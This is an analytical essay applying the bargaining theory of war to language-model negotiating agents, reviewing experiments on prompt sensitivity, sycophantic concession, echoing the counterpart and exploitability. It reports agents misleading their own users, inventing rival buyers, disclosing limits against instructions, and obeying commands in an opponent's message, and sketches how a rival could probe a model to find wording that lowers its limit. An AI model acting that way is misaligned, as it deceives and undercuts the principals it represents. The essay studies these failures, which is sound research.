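# Bargaining failures between AI agents that come from their training

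## What the bargaining theory of war predicts and what it assumes about the bargainers

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides dispute something, such as a strip of territory, and each can accept a division of it or fight. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so some division should leave both sides better off than a war would. The theory is meant to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Legal economists have long asked the same question about lawsuits that reach trial when a settlement would have cost less.

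The question now also arises for AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and exchange offers and arguments with a counterpart on behalf of a principal (the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake). Such an agent can miss or spoil a deal because of how its instructions are worded, because training has made it eager to please, because it slips out of its assigned role, or because it too readily believes a persuasive opponent. None of these appears in the theory's list of causes. Most of the evidence on them comes from simulated trade negotiations, not from wars.

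### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave the argument its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argues that if both sides know a war will cost them something, they could agree beforehand to the outcome they expect from it and avoid the costs. Many scholars had thought it enough to say that both sides expected to gain more from a war than it would cost them, but Fearon replies that this doesn't explain why they fought instead of settling.

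In his model, states A and B divide a prize worth 1, so that A gets x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, in the same units as the prize. If both sides are risk-neutral, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers peace if x > p − c_A, and B prefers peace if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which simplifies to x < p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting.

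This interval is the bargaining range, and its ends mark the sides' reservation values, the worst deals they would accept rather than fight. Suppose p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. Both sides would accept any deal that gives A a share from 0.5 to 0.7.

The width of the range is c_A + c_B, so the costs of war make room for a deal. A change in the balance of power moves the range without changing its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1, and B should expect bad terms but not a war. Fearon states three conditions for the result: both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory (even if they estimate it differently), neither side is risk-seeking, and the prize is divisible.

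### Why rational sides may still fight

Fearon sorts the existing explanations of war into those that rely on irrational leaders, those in which leaders enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the losses, and those in which rational leaders take the losses into account and still fight. He sets irrational leaders aside as a separate explanation, without dismissing their importance, because he argues that nobody can tell how much irrationality contributes to war without first knowing what fully rational states would do. He finds three logically sound mechanisms that could lead rational states to war.

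One is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose A does not know how much B minds a war, and thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.1. B will always accept a demand of 0.7. B will accept a demand of 0.9 only if its cost is 0.3, and otherwise there is a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. Demanding 0.9 still brings A an average of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a rational A demands 0.9 and runs a one-in-four risk of war. If B had no motive to misrepresent its cost, A could simply ask. But a B with high costs would gain by claiming low ones, and A knows it. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about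 both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it expected to win.

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 this year to 0.8 next year and stays there, both sides value each year at nine tenths of the year before, and a war still takes 0.1 from each side, once. Fighting now is worth 3.9 to B over all years. A split that gives A 0.6 every year would be worth 4.0 to B, and A would also prefer it to war. But from next year on A will be strong enough to demand 0.81, and nothing can hold it to 0.6. Even if A gives up the whole prize this year, B ends with about 2.7. B therefore attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not to prevent a later attack. Fearon describes two further versions. In one, striking first raises the odds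 of victory so much that no division is safe from surprise attack. In the other, the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as with the islands that Finland refused to cede to Stalin in 1939. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that in all three versions bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the whole surplus that peace would save. In the example, A's discounted gain in power is worth about 1.2, against a surplus of 0.2.

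Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three mechanisms. If only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, there may be no division between 0.5 and 0.7 to agree on. Yet states can usually add money or link the dispute to another one, and they could in principle take turns or draw lots. Powell took the point about lots further. Suppose a draw gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A's expected share is then 0.6, compared with 0.5 from war, and B's is 0.4, compared with 0.3. Both sides therefore prefer the draw to war even though the prize can't be divided, and the same reasoning covers sides that like to gamble. But the sides still need a way to make the loser accept the result. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist explanations of war instead of three.

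Scholars dispute how much the theory predicts. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war comes close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon partly agrees, conceding that secrets and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics and so cannot by themselves explain why some crises end in war and others do not. The theory is more reliable for comparative claims, such as that war becomes more likely as power shifts faster. An added source of failure likewise has to be judged by how it changes the rate of breakdown across many negotiations.

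AI researchers have largely adopted this framework. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) build much of their research agenda on information problems and commitment problems, and mention indivisibility in a footnote that cites Powell. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) uses the same two problems to classify failures of cooperation between self-interested learning agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) also name uncertainty and the inability to commit as major causes of costly conflict, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some risks come from agents' "general incompetencies or vulnerabilities" and not from their objectives. Bargaining failures that come from training would belong among those risks, but the theory has no variable for them.

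### Four assumptions about the bargainer

Two of the conditions Fearon lists concern the bargainers. They must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, and they must not be risk-seeking. His model also makes four other assumptions about them, some stated and some implicit in the notation.

In the model, a bargainer's preferences don't depend on how the dispute is described. Fearon never states this assumption, but A's utility depends only on the share x. If A would accept 0.55 of the territory in one draft of a treaty, A would accept it in any other draft that awards the same land on the same terms.

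Each bargainer also remains the same actor from start to finish. Even in the model of preventive war, which is about change over time, only the probability of victory changes. Fearon stresses that in his commitment problems, motivations never change and each side understands the other's perfectly. The model does not include a negotiator who starts out representing A and ends up arguing B's case.

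In the theory, bargainers change their beliefs only in response to informative signals. Suppose B can announce anything before A chooses its demand, and the announcement itself harms neither side. Fearon proves that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To change a rational opponent's mind, a state has to do something that a less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. Talk can matter in other settings, such as the repeated dealings Fearon mentions,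 where a reputation is at stake, but eloquence itself has no effect. Fearon also defines two analysts who reach different estimates of victory from the same facts as boundedly rational, so his account excludes wars caused by such disagreements.

Finally, the theory assumes that the negotiator wants what its principal wants. Fearon treats each state as one person, and says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would therefore be a more accurate name for his subject. If A's negotiator bears none of the costs of war, its floor rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If B's negotiator bears none either, B's limit falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and the range shrinks to a single point. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, which Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, describes as a potential mismatch between the interests of whoever acts and those of the person or entity they act for.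 The problem is relevant to AI because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, machine agents will often act for particular humans.

Human negotiators can violate all four assumptions, which is why leaders' biases are a rival explanation of war. In a language-model agent, the violations can come from how the agent is built.

### What a language-model agent is

A language-model agent has four parts. The model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It produces a reply by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places at the start of the text. In a negotiation, it typically sets out the agent's role, goal and limits ("you represent A; do not accept less than half"). The conversation history is everything both sides have written so far. Tools are functions the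 model can call by writing a command in a fixed format, for example to look up a market price, submit a formal offer or sign a contract.

An ordinary program connects these parts. At each turn it joins the system prompt and the history into one text, passes it to the model, and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. Then it waits for the counterpart's message and repeats. The history is the model's only memory of the talks from one turn to the next, unless a tool stores notes elsewhere.

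In Fearon's model, a message from B can change A's reservation value only if it gives A information about the odds or the costs. When A is an AI agent, its limit of 0.5 is usually a sentence in the same text as B's flattery, complaints and false claims. The language model has to infer from that text each time which side it is on and what it may accept. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than other messages, but this priority is a learned tendency and doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to its limit. An operator who wants a guarantee has to build it into the surrounding program, for instance by making the signing tool reject any share below 0.5.

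The tendencies that fill the gap come from training. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers then tune it to follow instructions, to please the people who rate its answers, or to earn rewards. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific review, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training. Developers may show the model examples of good replies, or have raters compare pairs of answers and then adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. They may also set it tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that has to run, and reinforce whatever led to success. But winning a rater's approval or passing a software test is not the same as getting a good bargain for A.

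### Breakdown and bad agreement

A negotiation can go wrong for A in two ways. A breakdown is a costly conflict, or a failure to reach a deal, even though the bargaining range was not empty. In the running example, if A and B fight, A can expect 0.5 and B 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is lost. A bad agreement is a deal that leaves the principal worse off than no deal would have, as when A's agent accepts 0.4 although war was worth 0.5 to A. This destroys nothing, because the shares still add up to 1 and B gains what A loses. A deal that gives A 0.52 is a poor result but not a bad agreement, because A still prefers it to fighting.

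The bargaining theory of war explains why bargaining breaks down even though breakdown is wasteful. A deal at 0.4 wastes nothing, so it isn't the kind of failure the theory covers. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, between parties whose interests partly agree and partly clash, that could have been improved for one party without harming another. The deal at 0.4 doesn't meet this definition either, because A could have done better only at B's expense. Fearon's model rules out such a deal, but only because it assumes that A is rational and so never accepts less than its reservation value.

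Most experiments with language-model negotiators measure something closer to bad agreements than to war. Typically one agent sells and another buys. If the seller's cost is 50 and the buyer's limit is 70, any price in between suits both. Researchers record the price and count cases where the seller accepts less than its cost, such as 40, or the buyer pays more than its limit, such as 80. They can also observe talks that end without a sale, but the agents then miss a joint gain of 20, and nothing is destroyed. A seller who accepts 40 shows that an agent will go below its reservation value, but it takes a further inference to conclude that the same agent would cause or prevent a war.

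The direction of the error decides which of the two outcomes follows. An error that lowers A's working limit below 0.5 makes bad agreements possible and, if anything, makes a deal more likely. If the error raises the limit above 0.7, it leaves no deal that both sides would accept, and talks break down even though both would have gained from a deal. A smaller increase, to 0.65 for example, leaves a range of only 0.05, and Fearon suggests that private information may do more damage when the range is narrow. A bad agreement can also lead to a breakdown later. If A's government repudiates a treaty that its agent signed at 0.4, B learns that A's signature does not bind A, and the next negotiation starts with a commitment problem that was not part of the dispute itself.

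## What makes a failure training-induced and non-human

If A's agent signs a treaty at 0.4, training is only one possible reason. The agent may have calculated badly, cared about B's welfare, or lost its instructions through a bug in the program that runs it. A quirk is a stable tendency that training leaves in a model and that serves neither the model's stated goal nor its principal. "Stable" means that the tendency recurs over many negotiations and pushes the result in a recognisable direction, so a single odd reply doesn't count.

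### Four things that resemble a quirk

Language models can acquire people's biases by learning from text that people wrote. One example is anchoring, in which the first number anyone mentions pulls later judgements towards it. The definition of a quirk, read literally, covers anchoring too, since training put it there and it serves nobody. But a model that repeats a human leader's bias gives scholars of war little new to explain, so the tendencies of interest here are those that people don't share.

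A lack of skill can also spoil a deal. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini in a trading game and found that neither could reliably propose valid trades. An agent that offers chips it doesn't own has failed to follow the game, which is different from conceding or holding out. To tell incompetence from a quirk, researchers have to check that the model can do the underlying task when nothing else interferes.

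An agent may also have unusual but consistent preferences. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that models were more altruistic than people in collective action problems, where individuals must sacrifice something for the group. Suppose A's agent counts B's welfare at a quarter of A's. A peaceful split is then worth x + 0.25(1 − x) to the agent, and war is worth 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.575, so the agent's floor falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. It could well sign an agreement at 0.45, which would be bad for A. But it would accept 0.45 and refuse 0.42 however the treaty was drafted. Fearon's model still describes such an agent, with a different utility function, and the harm to A is an ordinary principal-agent problem.

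Finally, the surrounding software may be at fault. The history of a long negotiation can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and a badly written program may then drop the oldest part, including the system prompt. An agent that no longer receives the instruction "do not accept less than half" will look as if it has drifted from its role. Any other model in the same program would have the same problem, and correcting the program would fix it.

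### Three tests

The case for calling a behaviour a quirk is strongest when three conditions hold. People given the same task, information and stakes do not show the behaviour. It varies between models depending on their post-training. And it appears without any change in the prize, the odds, the costs or either side's information.

Comparing models with people separates quirks from inherited biases, but a difference from people is not always a defect. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict the choices of 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. In all three model families tested, models predicted people worse after post-training than before. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, though within the Qwen family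 the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The gap was among the widest in reasoning tasks, where Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human errors. Losing such an error would make a model less human-like but a better negotiator.

Two chatbots from different companies may behave differently because of their pretraining rather than their post-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the instruction data originally used for the other, then measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only instruction data. The cleanest evidence about the effects of post-training therefore comes from comparing one model before and after it, or the same model after two kinds of post-training.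 Both main models in the study are small by current standards, and the biases were mostly ones already known in people, so the study doesn't show where non-human tendencies come from.

Changing an irrelevant detail can show whether a model's choice reflects a preference or a quirk. In Oh and Demberg (2025), *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, when the experimenters relabelled the options in moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", models' answers shifted in a way that no consistent set of values could explain.

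Cheung and colleagues found a behaviour that comes close to meeting all three conditions. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to a moral dilemma, so their advice flipped when the question asked about the opposite action. According to the news site 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for four models. The researchers also compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the bias probably comes from turning them into chatbots. An agent with this bias might answer "no" both to "Do you accept 0.55?" and to "Do you reject 0.55?", although the study didn't test this.

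Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, has since complicated the finding. Flipping a question can change the answer word, its position on the page and the verdict all at once, so Huang varied them separately over 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The largest biases were almost entirely preferences for a word or a position. Several of the newest models answered flipped questions consistently but still had a hidden bias towards one verdict. These are still irrelevant influences on a decision, but they differ from model to model, and an operator can't assume that an agent is free of them because it answers flipped questions consistently.

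### People and models in the same negotiation

Qian and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared people and models in bargaining, which, unlike a moral dilemma, involves a counterpart. Three players each began with ten chips of each colour, and the game had two, three or four colours depending on the version. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for a chip of any other colour. If one player valued a blue chip at $0.20 and another at $0.90, the first could trade it to the second for green chips, and they would share a gain of $0.70. Each player made three proposals in turn, offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse.

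In the study, 216 people played 144 games for real money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that estimate the other players' values from what they accept and refuse. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. In the three-colour game, people achieved 59 percent of this gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Across the three versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent and Gemini achieved 42 to 45 percent.

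People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. Both language models tended to offer more than they asked for, at ratios of up to five to one, and more often proposed trades that would leave them worse off. Other copies of the model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused. People fell between the Bayesian agents and the language models in how much they offered relative to what they asked for, so the models' generosity looks like an extreme version of something people also do.

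The study meets only one of the three conditions. It compares models with people in the same task, but it does not compare versions of a model with different post-training. The researchers suggest that training on cooperative dialogues rewarded the models for avoiding friction, but they say the causes "remain opaque". They also did not vary irrelevant details to see whether the offers changed. People, language models and Bayesian agents played only within their own groups. When identical agents play each other, a concession goes to another copy and need not lower the group's total, so the experiment does not measure how much a generous model would lose to a tougher opponent. Both models date from May 2024, and the players could exchange only offers, not arguments.

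Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked at how offers change during a negotiation. They reused human data from an earlier experiment on the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which left a bargaining range of $10,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times.

Shah and colleagues compared the pace of concessions by fitting each side's offers to an S-shaped curve, y = d + b tanh(ax − c), where x is the round and y is the offer. Here b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, and a is how abruptly they move. They then calculated a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. A value near 1 means the negotiator holds firm except for one short burst of concessions, and a value near 0 means they give ground steadily throughout. Human buyers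 scored 0.64, while buyers run by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008.

| Negotiator | Median price, free conversation | Median price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People settled in the middle of the range, while two of the models typically settled at the seller's minimum. That price is not a bad agreement, since it leaves the seller no worse off than keeping the house. The median prices hardly changed when the agents could send only numbers, so talk alone can't explain them. Some of the models, as sellers, also revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

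Shah and colleagues then rewrote the prompts to give one side or the other more time and better alternatives. Bargaining theory predicts that a seller who can wait will get a higher price than one who has to sell. With a full description of the house in the prompt, three of the models produced exactly the same median price for strong and weak sellers. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $235,000 and the strong seller $226,300. This failure is the opposite of prompt sensitivity, because a change that should have mattered had no effect or the wrong one.

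There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print for this part of the study give $225,000 as the buyer's target price, so a buyer that opens there and stays there may be following its instructions. They also report no human results for the rewritten versions, so the comparison with people covers only the original, balanced sale. The models differ from one another, with GPT-4.1-nano favouring sellers and GPT-4o-mini favouring buyers. Post-training may be the cause, but the models also differ in size and earlier training, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

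### Anchoring as a contrast

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a failure that people share. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played 100 games against themselves as buyer and seller. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80. To compare games, the researchers expressed every price as a fraction of the distance between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. The seller's first offer closely predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly).

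Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. The high correlation is weak evidence for that, since sensible opening offers that buyers accept almost at once would produce the same pattern. Even if they are right, anchoring is not a non-human failure, because psychologists first described it in people and a model can learn it from text. They also found that opening offers bunched at 50 and other multiples of five whatever the seller's cost was. This bias probably belongs in the same category, since human sellers like round numbers too.

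Ríos and colleagues also found what they call a "strategic signature" for each model. As the gap between cost and limit widened, the advantage passed from seller to buyer at about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. This looks more like a quirk, since it varies between models given the same task, but it could equally be a consistent preference. The researchers suggest that Gemini acts as if the item were worth more to it when it is the seller, and a stable valuation of that kind would fit easily into Fearon's model. They tested no people and did not vary post-training.

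### Borderline cases

Flattery is a harder case because people do it constantly. A human negotiator may praise a counterpart or give way on a small point as a tactic to get something larger later. People also concede out of politeness or to avoid a quarrel, so a model's concession isn't non-human just because it gets nothing in return. It differs from the human version in how often it happens and where it comes from. Post-training on raters' preferences can reward a model for agreeing even when nobody in the negotiation rewards it for doing so.

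Human delegates sometimes side with the other party. An ambassador may take a bribe or come to sympathise with the country where he is posted, but he still knows which government employs him, and economists can describe what he did by adding the bribe or the sympathy to his payoffs. They cannot explain echoing this way, because a buyer's agent that begins to talk like the seller has received nothing for it, and its instructions may still be in the text it reads. The rate of echoing also differs between model families, which suggests that training is a cause but does not show which stage of training is responsible.

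Groups of agents can also fail at decisions that a single agent with all the facts would get right. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, but facts held by single members should have led them to choose the better one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on other models 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models were able to judge the evidence.

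The result could matter in bargaining if several agents negotiated for a state and only one knew that B could not afford a war. Still, it is not a quirk in the sense used here. Anthropic did not test human groups, but it notes that the finding matches research on people, who also tend to discuss what everyone already knows and, once a consensus has formed, to ignore information that only one member has.

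### How far each failure lacks a human counterpart

Prompt sensitivity differs from human behaviour mostly in degree. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares it to a long-known problem in surveys, where small changes to a question shift people's answers. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gave people and models the same text-classification tasks. Changing the set of labels or their format affected both, but typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 versions of a prompt and found that models' answers generally varied more on texts that human coders also disagreed about. This evidence all comes from text labelling, but it suggests that both people and models will read an ambiguous treaty inconsistently, and that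 the layout of a clear treaty is more likely to change a model's reading than a person's.

Sycophantic concession differs from human concession in degree and in cause. The chip-trading game supports the difference in degree, although its players could not talk and so could not try to please anyone in words. Persona instability, at least in the form of echoing, is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind, because people rarely forget which side they are on during a negotiation. That judgement is based on the nature of the behaviour, since none of the experiments above measured it in people.

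Of the four failures, exploitability is the most mixed between human and training-induced. People fall for lies and skilful persuasion, so a model that believes a false claim about B's army makes a human mistake, though perhaps more often than people do. Anthropic points out that most applications test models on following users' requests, which gives them little practice with deceptive senders. The failure becomes different in kind from a human one when the agent obeys a command in its opponent's message. A diplomat would not normally mistake a letter from the other side for orders from his own government.

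## How the wording of a dispute changes what an agent will accept

Fearon's model requires a bargainer's reservation value to depend only on the stakes, but a prompt-sensitive agent's also depends on the wording. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) states the requirement more generally. It divides the description of a decision into the features that affect the payoffs and everything else, such as whether the person making an offer is called "Player A" or "Employee 47". If each set of payoffs has a single best response, an agent that always serves its principal must behave identically whenever the payoffs are the same. An agent whose behaviour changes with the other features is therefore making a mistake under at least one wording.

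### What an unstable limit does to bargaining

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A's agent should refuse any offer below 0.5, but the wording shifts the lowest offer it will accept by an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −d and d. B would get 0.3 from war and makes one final offer, knowing d but not the error.

If B offers A a share x, the agent accepts with probability (x − 0.5 + d)/2d. B then keeps 1 − x instead of the 0.3 it would get from war, so its average result is 0.3 + (0.7 − x)(x − 0.5 + d)/2d. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves B with less. B's average result is highest at x = 0.6 − d/2, but B never needs to offer more than 0.5 + d, the highest limit the agent can have. If d is at most 0.067, B therefore offers 0.5 + d and peace is certain. For larger d, B offers less than the highest limit and risks war, which has probability 0.75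 − 0.05/d.

| Size of error (d) | B's offer to A | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A quarter of disputes end in war when d = 0.1, and half do when d = 0.2. A deal is possible in every dispute, because the least the agent will accept is never more than 0.7, which is the most B would give up to avoid fighting.

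A small error benefits A, because B offers extra to be safe. The benefit disappears as the error grows, and at d = 0.3 every deal the agent accepts is a bad agreement. The result also depends on who makes the final offer. If A's agent made that offer, and the wording did not affect its judgement of B, it could demand 0.7 whatever its own limit was, and an error of up to 0.2 would do no harm.

### An error that A cannot disclose

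To B, this looks just like ordinary private information, but A does not know its agent's error either, so A has nothing to disclose or hide. A costly signal such as mobilising troops would not help, because the error is unrelated to how much A minds a war. A state that would lose little by fighting is right to turn down a poor offer, but when A's agent turns down 0.55 because the wording has pushed its limit to 0.58, A loses 0.05 by its own standards.

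B may be able to discover A's limit by testing, even though A can't tell B what it is. If A's agent runs on a commercial model, B can buy access to the same model, guess at the system prompt, and submit a draft treaty a thousand times. Suppose the wording completely determines the error, so that every copy has the same limit for the same draft. B then offers exactly that limit. With d at 0.2 or less, war no longer happens, but half the deals are bad for A, giving it less than 0.5. If B also writes the draft, it can deliberately manipulate A's agent by looking for the wording that lowers A's limit most.

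Testing is much less useful if the agent's limit varies at random from one run to the next, because B then learns the typical size of the error but not what it will be in the actual negotiation. A's principal can run the same tests, and can also ask its agent the question many times in different words and use the median answer. Both sides therefore have reason to find out how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from chance. No experiment so far has measured an agent's reservation value under many wordings of one dispute, so any estimate of d has to come from other tasks.

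### Rewording simple games

Dong and colleagues wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven standard economic games and varied the payoffs within each description. They used some of the descriptions to derive a formula that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. For a new description, they compared this formula with one fitted to that description and scored the difference on a scale from 0 (wording is irrelevant) to 1.

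The four models averaged 0.35, but scores varied widely between games. Choices between lotteries scored 0.05, games presented as a table of payoffs about 0.2, and the ultimatum game 0.48. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, which closely resembles B's final offer to A. The score is a worst case over all the ways of comparing the two formulas, and it can't be converted into a value of d, but it suggests that bargaining is among the tasks where wording matters most.

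Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the score by 80 percent in the payoff tables but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the payoffs when they are explicit, but can also lead it to elaborate on whatever story about fairness the wording implies. The four models are small or old. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, scored only 0.05 in the payoff tables, but the researchers did not test it on the ultimatum game.

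Tests of newer models are more reassuring. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 and three frontier models on a version of matching pennies, presented in 12 wordings. In this game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. When the models reasoned first and the payoffs favoured one action, their choices differed detectably between wordings in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce.

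The choice at the end of a negotiation is rarely so clear. A rational B offers as little as it thinks A will take, so A's agent has to compare two outcomes that are worth nearly the same. A's agent would probably give the same answer to an offer of 0.69 however it was worded, but B has no reason to offer that much. At 0.52, even a small effect from the wording could decide whether A's agent accepts.

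Other experiments report larger effects, on thinner evidence. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff in a game by the same number, which leaves the best reply to every move unchanged. The scaling still substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated, and the size of the change depended on the language of the prompt. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more often when a dilemma is presented as sharing with a friend than as business. That figure comes from rates reconstructed from earlier publications and adjusted by an assumed discount, not from a new experiment. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described one bluffing game in three ways and found large effects that differed between GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. It had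 only ten games per condition, and an analysis error produced false zeros in its first version.

### A user who adds nothing

An agent also reads messages from its own side. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent bargains differently when its user takes part. They used their framework, PRESENT, to compare 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one condition, both agents read their users' preferences in the prompt and bargained alone. In the other, one agent could consult a user, played by a language model, who also had to approve the deal. The payoffs were the same in both conditions.

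Agents with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 36 percent in a simple sale and close to zero in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods. It disappeared (−0.3 percent) when the user was passive and answered every question with a set phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". A user who took part only in the opening consultation produced about half the gain. The higher payout isn't a quirk, because useful guidance ought to affect how well an agent does.

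Misconduct followed a different pattern. Pan and colleagues used a language model to detect misconduct such as misreporting an offer or inventing a rival buyer, and checked the model against human labels.

| User | Change in payout | Games with misconduct towards the user | Games with misconduct towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

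The figures for misconduct towards the user have no baseline, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. The rise in misconduct towards the counterpart, from 2.6 to 3.7 percent, is better evidence of prompt sensitivity, because the passive user's set phrase contains no information about the dispute. That rise is small and may have another cause, because agents with a user had to ask for the user's preferences, which a passive user would not reveal. A further test on four of the models counts against this explanation. Agents that had an active user and could read the preferences in their prompt misbehaved towards the counterpart in 7.8 percent of games, compared with 1.1 percent for the same models without a user. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the difference between having an active user and having none.

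The misconduct brought no advantage, as its correlation with payout was close to zero. The rate of misconduct varied greatly by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its active user in half of its games, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6 percent.

Agents with an active user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17 percent of games compared with 3 percent for agents on their own. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterpart that the price was non-negotiable. Human negotiators bluff like this too, and Pan and colleagues do not count it as misconduct. But a bluff can cause a breakdown if the counterpart believes it, because the bargaining range then looks narrower than it is.

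### Wording and chance in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested wording in military crises, though mostly by asking a model for advice rather than having two agents bargain. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models what the United States should do in a confrontation with China over Taiwan. The models gave quite different answers even to an identical prompt. In one reply, GPT-4 advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In another, it advised spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing sailors to use non-lethal force.

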